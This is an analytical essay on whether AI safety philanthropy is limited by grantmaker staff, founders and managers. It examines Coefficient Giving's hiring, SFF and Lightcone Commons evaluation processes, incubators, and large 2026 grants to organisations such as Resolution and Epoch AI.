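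Hazell's direct experience is better evidence of a shortage of grantmakers than these averages. He regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject proposals that were plausibly above its bar, or leave them in a queue for too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. In 2023, by contrast, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* described grantmakers as having more promising projects than they had money to fund.

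The $30 million figure probably overstates what one more grantmaker would achieve, because some of the money would have reached the same recipients anyway. If a new hire renews a $25 million grant to an established group and helps start two new groups with $3 million each, they have moved $31 million, but perhaps only $6 million of it depended on them. Muehlhauser also claimed only that an empty post would delay the money by a year. That delay is serious if AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years, as Coefficient Giving believes, but less serious if it is decades away.

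### Why creating a grantee takes so long

Muehlhauser divided his colleagues' work into judging incoming proposals, renewing earlier grants, and creating new grantees. Hazell said that judging proposals included asking applicants to expand one part of a budget and cut another, hire for a role they had not considered, or meet milestones before receiving the second half of the money. He also had to persuade senior colleagues, who lacked the time to study each project, that a grant was worth making.

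Renewals can be much quicker than first grants, since the grantmaker already knows the group and has seen its work. They can also be very large. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, which publishes research on AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had given over the previous four.

Creating a grantee is a form of active grantmaking, in which the funder decides what should exist and finds someone to build it. The grantmaker has to study a problem, work out what is missing, design a project, approach possible founders, and help the chosen one get started. Any of these steps can fail, and the first grant may be small because the organisation is new. Suppose, for illustration, that creating a group takes three months and leads to a $1 million grant, while a renewal takes two weeks and moves $20 million. The renewal moves more than 100 times as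 much money per hour of work. Differences like this are why a funder that wants to create organisations needs more staff even if its budget stays the same.

Part of the shortage therefore comes from Coefficient Giving's decision to do more of the slowest kind of work to fill the gaps its open calls left. Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders were scarce too, but argued that grantmakers could find more by searching longer, especially outside their own networks.

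### Alexander's five organisations

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that money had to sit idle. He named five organisations that he said could each use another $10 million in ways Coefficient Giving should consider worthwhile: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The first three study or test the dangerous abilities of AI models, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. Alexander said he hadn't thought the list through, but if it was even roughly right, one grantmaker could have granted $50 million without creating anything new.

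Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups, but he described four kinds: those that wanted other funders, those whose plans fell below the funding bar, those waiting for an investigation, and those that found new uses for money soon after their last grant, when Coefficient Giving could not recheck every grantee every few months. Doubling Coefficient Giving's staff would help only the last two kinds.

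Outsiders don't know which reason applied to which group, so they can't tell how much of Alexander's $50 million funders would give out if they had more grantmakers. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year. Alexander's list is therefore evidence that these groups could use larger grants, rather than that Coefficient Giving had overlooked them.

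Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which temporarily hires people, sometimes including him, to recommend millions of dollars of grants after a month or two of work. He argued that if this method works, Coefficient Giving should be able to use it, and if it doesn't, SFF may be doing harm and should stop. Muehlhauser replied that many of SFF's grantees were groups Coefficient Giving was happy to fund generously. In some other cases he knew of specific reasons for doubt, and he wondered whether people with more time would have made the same decisions. He expected most of the staff time from the new round to go to strategy and active grantmaking, at least on his team, while SFF mainly responds to applications.

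This reply explains why Coefficient Giving wants more thorough grantmakers, but it does not show that less thorough ones would do harm. A part-time evaluator may choose worse grants than a full-time one and still do more good than leaving the post empty. The commenter Larks suggested an easier improvement, which is for Coefficient Giving to tell SFF why it had not fully funded particular applicants. SFF could then fund groups that need a second funder or are waiting in Coefficient Giving's queue, and look harder at groups that Coefficient Giving has negative information about.

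### How many workers should each grantmaker support?

Marcus Abramovitch of the Falcon Fund disputed the claim with a rough calculation. He extrapolated from McAleese's estimates of the field's workforce, assuming exponential growth, and got about 1,400 full-time workers in May 2026. He put the number of full-time grantmakers at 50, or one for every 28 workers. If the average organisation has about ten workers, a figure he got from Claude, each grantmaker would have fewer than three organisations to follow. Abramovitch thought a typical grantmaker could handle many more, particularly since renewals need less review and many people in the field work for companies or governments that don't need grants.

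A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that Abramovitch was using the wrong ratio. The grantmaker argued that grantmakers also fund people who are not yet in the field, so the better comparison is with everyone who could work on AI safety if paid to. The grantmaker added that renewals can involve advice on strategy and help with important hires, and gave the example of a colleague who worked closely with Heron AI Security on new information security programmes.

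Abramovitch was not convinced, arguing that the ratio of grantmakers to workers must matter to some extent. If the field had one grantmaker for every worker, he wrote, some of the grantmakers should plainly do the work themselves. He also doubted that the number of people who could join the field was a very useful measure, since by some accounts nearly everyone could. He is right that a shortage of grantmakers relative to money does not prove that more people should become grantmakers. If good researchers are also scarce, someone who could do either job may be more useful as a researcher.

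The ratio depends heavily on how a funder works, so it does not settle the dispute. Manifund's estimates of staff and expected grants give some idea of its range.

| Funder | Expected grants in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety | Expected grants per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1bn | 75 | $13m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200m | 18 | $11m |
| Macroscopic | up to $100m, all causes | 11 | up to $9m |
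| Astralis Foundation | $100m | 12 | $8m |
| SFF | $64m | 10, plus 12 part-time evaluators | $6m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40m | about 1 | $40m |

These counts include operations and other support staff, so they are higher than the number of grantmakers. Manifund's count of 75 for Coefficient Giving combines 43 people who work on grants in AI-focused teams with a share of Coefficient Giving's other staff. SFF's ten include engineers who build its software.

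A small staff can give away a lot of money. The most striking case is the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with roughly one member of staff. Its $40 million forecast for 2026 is doubtful, but even half that amount would be more per person than at any other funder in the table. The fund publishes too little about its grants to tell whether they are as good as Coefficient Giving's.

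### More than 1,500 applicants

The hiring round that Muehlhauser was advertising gave his critics another argument. Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline to 24 May because it had too few applications. In late June, a forum user posted a rejection email in which Coefficient Giving told candidates that more than 1,500 people had applied. Some of them probably wanted to work on biosecurity, since the roles covered all global catastrophic risks. But if only 1 percent could have done the job well, that would be 15 people, a quarter to a half of Hazell's estimate for the whole profession.

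Coefficient Giving said that candidates had been helped to stand out by experience in AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, good ideas for grants, and a written assignment that dealt clearly with uncertainty and trade-offs. Perhaps few applicants had all three. Hazell agreed that plenty of bright young people wanted the jobs, but he had met many in earlier hiring rounds who lacked other traits he considered important.

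Alexander had taken an earlier remark by Hazell to mean that candidates needed about six years of relevant experience. Hazell and Muehlhauser both rejected that reading. Muehlhauser named four colleagues whom Coefficient Giving had hired during or soon after their studies, and said all of them had moved a lot of money within 18 months. Another commenter noted that the four had attended Harvard or Oxford, so they may not be typical of the young people who apply.

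A shortage of managers better explains the low number of hires. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving sometimes hired the runner-up when its first choice declined, but that it would not hire anyone below its bar, partly because managers had little time to spare. Hazell thought that experienced people who could build and lead teams were much harder to find than junior grantmakers. He also noted that a busy manager may struggle to check a grantmaker's judgement, whereas a researcher's work can be reviewed before publication.

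Several commenters thought that these reasons could not justify leaving millions of dollars unspent, and one replied that Coefficient Giving should then hire more managers. By Muehlhauser's figures, a manager who could supervise five new grantmakers would allow them to give out at least $150 million a year. Coefficient Giving should therefore be willing to pay a great deal for such a person, or to accept more risk with junior staff. Hazell himself wrote that Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly.

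Peter Slattery, another commenter, suggested that candidates could start with very small grants or part-time work, so that funders could see their judgement before giving them larger budgets. This would test candidates better than an application form and could save managers time later, though somebody would have to review the early grants. A participant in the discussion of *What's wrong with grantmaking* was developing an introductory course on AI safety grantmaking, which might prepare more people for a trial with a small budget.

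### Could grantmakers check less?

A funder with plenty of money but too few staff can also spend less time on each grant. A commenter named Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving did not lower its standard of investigation instead of hiring.

An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose half of all proposals are good, each good one produces 10 units of value, and a grantmaker can investigate 10 proposals thoroughly or 20 quickly in a month. The grantmaker funds 90 percent of the good proposals and 10 percent of the bad ones after thorough investigations, compared with 80 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones after quick checks.

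| Method | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Value of the good projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thorough investigations | 4.5 | 0.5 | 45 units |
| Twenty quick checks | 8 | 3 | 80 units |

Quick checks produce 35 more units of benefit than thorough investigation but also fund 2.5 more bad projects. If bad projects only waste money that would have sat idle, quick checks are much better. Thorough investigation is better only if each bad project does more than 14 units of harm, which is more than a good project's benefit. A funder should therefore reserve thorough investigation for projects that could do serious damage, such as risky political campaigns or research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. One commenter cited Coefficient Giving's old grant to OpenAI as a decision that looks terrible in hindsight.

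Quick checks have other limits. Another commenter noted that legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, even when the grants are small, and that grants to individuals or across borders can need extra work. The example also assumes that the grantmaker has 20 proposals to check. If only ten arrive, checking them twice as fast won't bring in more proposals.

Hazell said in June that AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. In September, Coefficient Giving reported that it had shortened its investigations and removed some steps, especially for grants clearly above its bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million towards the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after its first conversation with him. This is one favourable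 case, and Coefficient Giving did not publish average times from before and after the changes.

Grants have also become larger. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its grants to Epoch, Redwood Research and Resolution total about $298 million, nearly 30 percent of the $1 billion it expects to commit to AI safety this year. Larger grants let the same staff give away much more money, so the total could have grown even if staff still lack time for small or unfamiliar projects. In September, Coefficient Giving also handed its funding for people changing careers, and the many small decisions involved, to BlueDot Impact.

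Even after these changes, Coefficient Giving said in September that staff time was the main limit on its impact and that it was "hiring aggressively". But by 15 October its careers page listed no open roles, according to Manifund. It still accepted general expressions of interest, and it may have paused hiring while managers trained new staff.

The other large funders were hiring little as well. By 1 November, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis had no open posts on their job pages. Of the five funders that expected to give the most in 2026, only the OpenAI Foundation was advertising grantmaking jobs in AI safety. These funders may recruit by approaching people privately, which would suit a search for senior people. Still, the lack of advertised posts makes it hard to believe that a shortage of willing applicants was the main obstacle in late 2026.

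### Does active grantmaking work?

In a July comment that he described as quickly written, Aaron Scher argued that a funder's need for grantmakers depends on whether money and strong applicants are scarce or plentiful.

| Money | Strong applicants | What grantmakers should do, according to Scher |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Plentiful | Choose the best applicants, which is important but may not take many people |
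| Plentiful | Plentiful | Fund most of them with a fairly low bar, perhaps with extra staff to screen out harmful projects |
| Scarce | Scarce | Do research or other direct work themselves, or raise money |
| Plentiful | Scarce | Possibly stop hiring and move to direct work, unless they can create good applicants |

Scher thought Coefficient Giving was closest to the last case. Hiring more people to read applications would then achieve little, because few applications would be worth funding. He concluded that the value of more grantmakers depends on whether active grantmaking works, that is, whether new staff can bring good projects into existence. He suspected that this was very hard, because most field-building is hard, and suggested that ordinary field-building might be a better use of the money.

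His argument is sound for a single funder, but AI safety has several funders in different situations. Coefficient Giving had plenty of money, while the Corrigibility Research Fund had more good applications than it could pay for. An extra grantmaker could do some good by referring applications from the Corrigibility Research Fund to Coefficient Giving. Hazell's account of good proposals waiting in a queue also suggests that Coefficient Giving had enough strong applicants in at least some areas.

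The public evidence on active grantmaking is thin. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with it so far and attributed much of this to finding people outside the team's immediate networks who could build large organisations. He did not say how many organisations this created, how much staff time they took, or how many attempts failed. Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe.

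One of the successes Hazell could discuss was MATS. Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when it was a side project of some Stanford students. Its first cohort had five fellows, and recent ones have had around 100. This is a good argument for funding small, uncertain projects early. But the students already had the idea, so it is much weaker evidence that a funder can design an organisation and recruit someone to run it.

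Buhl, who had done some work at an incubator, doubted that step. In Buhl's experience, founding one organisation yourself usually does more good than persuading other people to found two, because a vision is hard to pass on and most talented people already have something good to do. Scher wanted grantmakers to show how money, applicants and their own time combine to produce results. Even a simple list of the organisations that Coefficient Giving tried to create, with the months of staff time spent on each and what became of them, would provide much of what he wanted. Several of the largest new grants were made in 2026, so their results will take longer.

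### SFF's part-time recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recruits outside experts, whom it calls recommenders, for one grant round at a time instead of keeping a large permanent staff of grantmakers. It used 12 in 2025 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025) and 12 again in 2026. Six of the 2026 recommenders were to work on the main track, which was expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million, and the rest on two tracks for projects that support freedom or fairness (*SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, 2026).

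Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar to an applicant would do, given what the applicant has already received. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls this a marginal value function. Suppose a recommender thinks each $1,000 given to project A would do ten units of good until A has $50,000 and four after that, while each $1,000 given to project B would do six. The recommender's money goes to A until it has $50,000, then to B. A computer program cycles through the recommenders, giving each one's next dollars to the applicant where they think the money would do the most good. The recommenders then discuss their disagreements and change their estimates, and the program recalculates the grants.

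This relies heavily on a few people's time. SFF expected each recommender to work about 30 hours, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* by the blogger thezvi (2026). Twelve people working 30 hours each would spend 360 hours on a round that recommended $63 million, or about $175,000 per hour. Even if they worked three times as long, they would together spend little more than half a year of one full-time employee's work. SFF's staff also work on each round, and other people help filter the applications, so the total time is higher.

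About 40 of those people are "speculators", each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants. An applicant who receives one is guaranteed a place in the next round. The speculators therefore do some of the first checks, and a strong applicant can receive some money months before the main decision.

The 2026 round overloaded this system. Thezvi, taking part for the fourth time, had more than 200 applications to review even after this filter. Dividing 30 hours equally among 200 applications would leave nine minutes for each. He always spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. The rules required recommenders to look at every application more than once, often in short sessions that he found unproductive. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down", though he remained positive about it overall and said better software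 had already helped.

Thezvi also wrote that the opportunities were much better than before, and that he would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more money. This supports Alexander's view that part-time evaluators can find useful places for money. But it's one recommender's judgement, and he admits he was short of time. Nobody has published a comparison of the results of SFF's and Coefficient Giving's grants.

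Some of the round's problems came from disagreements that more time would not have resolved. SFF's organisers asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were disputed. According to Manifund, the organisers later said earlier messages had wrongly described this panel as able to approve or veto grants. At least one of the four named members, FAR AI, is a nonprofit research group that depends on grants, so SFF was asking a potential competitor of its applicants for advice.

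### Monthly rounds at Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka designed Lightcone Commons to use the same kind of process with fewer demands on evaluators. According to his launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), evaluators rank projects by where they think the next dollar would do the most good. Funders can follow those rankings, make their own, or bring their own evaluators. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one has $2 million and the other $1 million, and both want the project to receive $90,000, the first pays $60,000 and the second $30,000. If only the first wants the project to receive more than $90,000, that funder pays all of the extra.

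A screening team first reads and labels the applications. Evaluators can then stay within subjects they know, and they do not have to read every application or attend meetings. This should avoid much of what went wrong at SFF, though evaluators may miss an unusual project if none of them considers it part of their subject.

The platform also saves funders' time. Habryka thought a funder who brought a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours, compared with about 50 hours for one who wanted to choose projects directly. A busy donor with new AI wealth could therefore give without first building a foundation. But Habryka suggested that donors who didn't know whom to trust spend about ten hours reading and watching debates.

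Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them. If the first round distributes $45 million and every funder pays the full fee, 15 evaluators would share up to $900,000, or $60,000 each on average. Some will receive much less, because the platform lowers its fees for large funders and has waived them for the Long-Term Future Fund. The payment gives experts a reason to spend more time on the work, but also to compete for donors' confidence, which may reward persuasive writing as well as good judgement.

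Lightcone Commons originally planned a round every three months. An applicant who met the August deadline would wait two months for a decision and up to another month for the money, while one who narrowly missed it would wait about five months for a decision. By November, Lightcone Commons was aiming for monthly rounds, which Habryka hoped to reach in early 2027. He expected monthly rounds to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. In the meantime, "direct grantors" can make immediate grants from their own budgets, and the platform repays them from the first money the next round gives to the same project.

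Monthly rounds could take more of the evaluators' time. Habryka expected each evaluator to spend at least 40–50 hours getting started and 20–30 hours on each quarterly round. If every monthly round took as long, the regular work would rise from 80–120 hours a year to 240–360. The increase should be smaller, because each round would have fewer new applications and evaluators could keep their earlier rankings. But the platform had not yet shown it could keep to its quarterly schedule. Its first recommendations were due around 23 October, and by 1 November it had published no results, although Manifund found signs that at least some grantees had heard back.

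The evaluators are also familiar from other funds. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were both SFF recommenders in 2025, Alexander has worked for SFF too, and Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* called for many more evaluators of new projects. Lightcone Commons can make better use of existing evaluators, but it will add new ones only if it also gives budgets to people who have not made grants before.

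## Are there enough founders and managers to build and enlarge organisations?

Grantmakers can only fund organisations that somebody can run. New organisations need founders to choose a problem, raise money and hire the first staff. Existing ones need managers to grow, since a founder who supervises eight people well probably can't supervise forty. McAleese suspected in 2023 that experienced leaders were what the field lacked most, and several people who run or staff AI safety organisations have since made similar claims. Most of the evidence comes from interviews. The large grants of 2026 will provide a better test, because their recipients now have to hire.

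### Why team leads are slow to produce

MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, and that growing too fast can overwhelm an organisation's senior staff. Organisations therefore turned away promising people even when they had the money to hire them, and looked for candidates who could set their own direction. The hardest skill to teach was "research taste", which includes choosing promising questions and judging how large a project should be.

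A simple calculation shows why this could hold the field back for years. Suppose each lead supervises five juniors, one of whom becomes a lead after four years. The number of leads then doubles every four years, growing by about 19 percent a year. The four years are a guess, but even with two years of training, the number of leads would grow by only about 41 percent a year. Private grants for AI safety will at least double in 2026 alone if Coefficient Giving meets its forecast.

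People who already lead teams elsewhere could fill the gap sooner. Many of them work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Coefficient Giving believes many staff there could do more good by starting their own projects. But these companies need experienced leads too, and a nonprofit can't offer shares. Anthropic's stock-market listing could help in 2027, when employees who have sold some shares will find it easier to take a pay cut. It could also lead others to stay until they can sell.

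Other experienced people work outside AI altogether. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, operations and law, who called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. One reason, MATS Research's interviews suggest, is that employers most trust candidates they have worked with or whom a colleague they know strongly recommends. Managers from other industries seldom have either advantage, so some of the shortage may come from how organisations choose people. Still, 15 years in consulting may not prepare someone to run a research team, and these 13 cases don't show how many outsiders would succeed.

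### What organisation leaders report

The surveys all report a need for people who can work without much direction, but contain less about founders and managers. BlueDot Impact spoke with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. Its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that their main difficulty was finding people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. That description fits both good managers and good researchers who don't manage anyone.

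In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism who considered leadership, policy expertise and media work more neglected than research talent. Clay argued that the available programmes steer young people towards research. A survey by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives this argument some support. 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations how newcomers could build their skills, and the first six programmes in its *Survey results* (2025) are all courses or fellowships rather than incubators. But the question was about getting a job, so few leaders would have thought to recommend a programme for founders.

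Employers' needs may also have changed since 2024. MATS Research, which published an earlier report on technical teams in May 2024, later explained that there had been less demand then for people who could create new lines of research, because most organisations had one such person, usually the founder, and hired everyone else to carry out the founder's ideas. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected these people to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work on experiments. If they are right, the field will need more of these people, who take the longest to train.

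In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that the field gives researchers and well-known writers more status than founders, which drives potential founders away and slows the growth of research organisations. Kidd declared a conflict of interest because he is a founder, and called the post "a lot of hot takes".

A commenter on the post agreed that more people should start organisations but found the argument weak. The commenter thought the best organisations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problem while running them. On this view, rewarding founders more and writers less could reduce the supply of good founders. The commenter also pointed out that the most obvious examples of AI safety founders are the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. Anyone who thinks those companies have made AI more dangerous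 has reason to care more about who founds an organisation than about how many people try.

All of these samples are small, and the same well-connected people may have answered more than one survey. Employers in any field would like more experienced applicants, so it would be more informative to know how long organisations took to fill management posts, how many offers candidates turned down, and whether higher pay led candidates to accept. None of the surveys reports this.

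### Can programmes produce founders?

*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the number of people who try to start organisations depends partly on how much they have to give up to try. Someone with a safe job may have to spend months raising money before knowing whether the project can begin. A first grant of $25,000 can pay for a trial and make the decision to try easier. The fund's predecessor made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million over about nine years, so funding many attempts can cost less than one large grant. The fund expects most of its own grants to achieve little and hopes a few big successes will justify the rest.

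Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, offers founders far larger sums. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three levels of funding:

| Level | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | Testing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2m to $20m | Launching and enlarging an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
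| Scale | $20m to over $200m | A large new organisation with an outstanding team, or the growth of one with a strong record |

A founder whose idea works after three months can apply for the next level at once. People can apply for pre-seed money before setting up a legal entity, and those with strong proposals may go straight to a short pitch meeting. These arrangements remove much of the uncertainty about fundraising, at least for people whom Coefficient Giving already finds convincing. Coefficient Giving warned that it would not answer every submission.

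Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress", so the programme also recruits founders. It uses scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals, and works with other organisations on pitch days and workshops. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that some ideas suit an existing organisation better, and it will consider proposals for a new team inside one. Such a team still needs a lead, but it can share the organisation's finance staff, security and reputation, so this route may need fewer capable people than starting a separate organisation for every idea. Tailwind is too new to have results.

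Several incubators, which help people choose an idea and start an organisation, have reported results. The largest claims come from Halcyon Futures, which makes grants and investments in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. It says it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which went on to raise $500 million, and has supported 200 career changes. According to Manifund, Halcyon publishes no other results. The money raised averages almost $17 million per launch, but a few venture-backed companies could account for most of it. The totals also cover all three fields, and some of the founders might have started without Halcyon's help.

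BlueDot Impact has been more open about its difficulties. It brought seven people to its London office for five days in the autumn of 2025, hoping to form at least one pair of co-founders. By the end of the first day, staff could see that none of the seven would start something together, according to *A BlueDot incubator v1*. The seven had signed up for a course, and were told after they arrived that staff had turned it into an incubator. BlueDot Impact's *Announcing incubator week v2* reported that one participant's startup, Exona, which prices the risks of AI models, did receive a £50,000 grant and had since raised more money and begun hiring.

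BlueDot now asks people to come with a possible co-founder, and offers up to $200,000 to teams whose pitches it backs. In May 2026, a listing on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* reported that the first three cohorts had produced 11 companies and raised more than $500,000. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* later gave totals of 50 participants and more than $10 million in outside funding. All these figures come from BlueDot, and an AI system wrote the May listing. If both money totals are right, one or two large investments may explain most of the increase. BlueDot describes the subjects its alumni work on, such as detecting undeclared computing power to support treaties, but doesn't say how much each organisation raised or how many are still operating.

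Catalyze Impact ran a pilot incubator for eleven organisations in London in the winter of 2024–25 and reported that several had already received initial funding. *Founder Toolkit*, a list of resources for founders, also includes the Future of Life Foundation's incubator and Seldon Lab, which runs a 12-week programme for young companies in San Francisco.

These programmes have shown that they can help people start organisations, but it is much less clear that they can produce leaders who could use $20 million a year. Money raised is a poor measure of their success at this, particularly when donors are looking for new places to give. A better test would be how many of the organisations still exist after three years and whether people outside the incubator use their work. Among the programmes with known dates, only Catalyze's pilot and BlueDot's first cohorts are at least a year old, so it is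 too early to apply this test.

### What four large grants are meant to build

Four research organisations received or secured unusually large sums in 2025 and 2026. Resolution works on how to align AI systems far more capable than people, and Redwood Research works mainly on controlling AI systems that might act against their users. Epoch AI tracks AI progress, and FAR AI does research and runs workshops for the field.

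| Organisation | Money | Staff before | Planned growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108m, plus up to $52m on conditions | Seven named founders, plus researchers joining from two existing groups | 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years |
| Redwood Research | Over $70m for two years | No figure in the announcement | "Scale up", with no number given |
| Epoch AI | $68m for three years | No figure in the announcement | Roughly triple its capacity |
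| FAR AI | Over $30m committed in 2025 | 15 researchers | More than 30 researchers within a year |

Coefficient Giving alone funded the first three grants. FAR AI's money came from several sources, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Resolution is the clearest example of how quickly funders can commit money to the right founders. Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant to Resolution within six weeks of their first conversation. Resolution launched in June 2026, and Pirate Wires (2026) reported the grant in early July. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at the UK's AISI and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a permanent university post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how AI models learn. Few founders have such records, so this case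 is weak evidence of how quickly an unknown applicant could get funding.

The same example shows how a new organisation can use up the field's existing research leads. All seven named founders came from AISI's alignment team or Timaeus, and more researchers from both groups were to join them. In its launch post, Resolution said that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was already making it hard to spend the field's money. It acknowledged that it might add to the shortage by recruiting the same people. It does not plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, so at first it will do little to train replacements.

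Resolution argues that these people should work together because their ideas depend on each other. For example, one group might learn when to intervene in a model's training while another works out what the intervention should be. If the groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get about six exchanges, whereas daily contact would allow many more. To keep the advantages of small teams, Resolution plans to give a handful of research directors wide control over their own subjects and hiring, with all of them reporting to Irving. That limits how many people he has to supervise, but it makes growth depend on finding the directors.

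Resolution was still recruiting in September. Its job advertisement *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* was for researchers at several levels to join a new philosophy team whose agenda was still being developed. According to an AI-generated summary on the *Opportunities Board*, an operations advertisement from July mentioned growth to more than 60 staff in six months. That is much faster than the 40 to 80 in two years that Resolution gave at its launch. A team that grows from a dozen people to 60 in six months will have four newcomers for every original member.

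FAR AI's plans create a similar problem on a smaller scale. In its January announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it also promised a fellowship for at least 20 people a year, a new technical governance team, and a third annual workshop. If FAR AI added 15 researchers and 20 fellows in one year, each of its original 15 researchers would have more than two newcomers to help. But some of the new staff may be senior enough to share this work, and the fellows may come in separate groups. Without a later headcount, we can't tell whether FAR AI doubled its research team on schedule.

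Epoch's new grant is worth about $22.7 million a year, compared with less than $8.5 million a year from Coefficient Giving over the previous four years. That is at least 2.7 times the earlier rate, close to the promised tripling of capacity. But "capacity" could mean staff, projects or budget. If it means budget, the tripling doesn't yet show how much more work Epoch can do.

Redwood's grant comes to more than $35 million a year. Redwood Research was already recruiting technical, generalist and operations staff in February 2026, so it already planned some growth before Coefficient Giving announced the money. Coefficient Giving said in September that it was especially proud of cases, including Redwood and Epoch, where its grantmakers had encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans. Good organisations may have kept their plans small because they had learned not to expect much money, or a funder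 with money to spend may have talked them into growing faster than they would have chosen.

BlueDot's chief executive said in October 2026 that it had grown from 6 to 20 people in six months and would reach about 50 within another year. At least 14 of the 20 had therefore been there for six months or less. If it reaches 50, most of its staff will have joined since then, and people who are fairly new themselves will have to manage many of them.

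### What one grant pays for

Resolution has published enough for a rough estimate of its funding per person, although it has not said how long the grant will last. Suppose it employs an average of 50 people over the grant period, which allows for gradual growth within its target range.

| If the grant lasts | Base grant only, per staff member per year | With the full conditional sum |
|---|---|---|
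| Two years | $1.08m | $1.60m |
| Three years | $0.72m | $1.07m |
| Four years | $0.54m | $0.80m |

Salaries alone would not use up these amounts. The philosophy advertisement lists five pay levels, from $236,000 to $930,000, with strong researchers who can run their own projects expected to start at $236,000 or $346,000. The July operations post paid $198,000. If the average employee costs $400,000 a year including benefits, a staff of 50 would cost $20 million a year, or $60 million over three years. That is 56 percent of the base grant and 38 percent of the full $160 million.

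That would leave $48 million to $100 million for computing power, offices, security and a small budget for grants to other researchers. Resolution wants computing power for small and medium experiments and for AI models that help with the research, and it doesn't plan any large training runs. The other three organisations did not give a split between pay and computing in their announcements, so the same calculation isn't possible for them.

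### Do higher salaries add capacity?

Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries, and tells Tailwind applicants that a founder's worries about pay can usually be resolved. Higher salaries can let an independent organisation do work it otherwise could not, for example by hiring an experienced engineer who would leave a frontier developer for $450,000 but not for $250,000.

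Resolution's salaries are high for a nonprofit but less so compared with its competitors'. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026), a job advertisement from February, offered £250,000 to £270,000 (about $335,000 to $360,000), and Anthropic's employees can also hold shares in the company. Most researchers at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center earn $150,000 to $400,000, according to its *Researcher (expression of interest)*. A comparison using Berkeley salaries would favour the companies more, since pay in London is generally lower.

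Higher pay becomes expensive when an organisation has to raise its existing staff's salaries as well. For example, an organisation with 20 people earning $250,000 each might have to offer $350,000 to attract five more, and raise everyone to the same level. Its annual salary bill would grow from $5 million to $8.75 million, so each extra person would cost $750,000 a year. If five of the original staff would have left without the rise, the organisation would otherwise have had 15 people and a salary bill of $3.75 million. It would then be spending $5 million more to have ten more people, or $500,000 each. Retaining good people can justify a pay rise even when headcount barely changes.

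As with AISI's recruits, the field gains most from people who did not already work on safety. Someone who leaves a frontier developer's safety team at least adds to the work done outside the companies. Resolution's founders already worked on alignment outside the companies, so the gain from hiring them depends on whether they do better work together. Resolution's high salaries could also force smaller groups to pay more just to keep their staff.

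### Does computing power?

Some research needs more computing power. A team that tests whether a model hides its abilities may have more good ideas for experiments than it can afford to run. Extra computing power would let it run those experiments without another manager. It may also help the organisation attract researchers who could otherwise work at a frontier developer.

Resolution hopes to do much more eventually. It argues that AI coding agents and AI's recent progress in mathematics have made some automated alignment research possible. Its original fundraising target was $100 million to $150 million, and it wanted to be ready to raise at least ten times as much if it could show that many lines of research could run in parallel. One organisation might then use $1 billion or more, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the whole field in 2026. The shortage of leads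 would matter much less if each lead could direct the equivalent of dozens of researchers.

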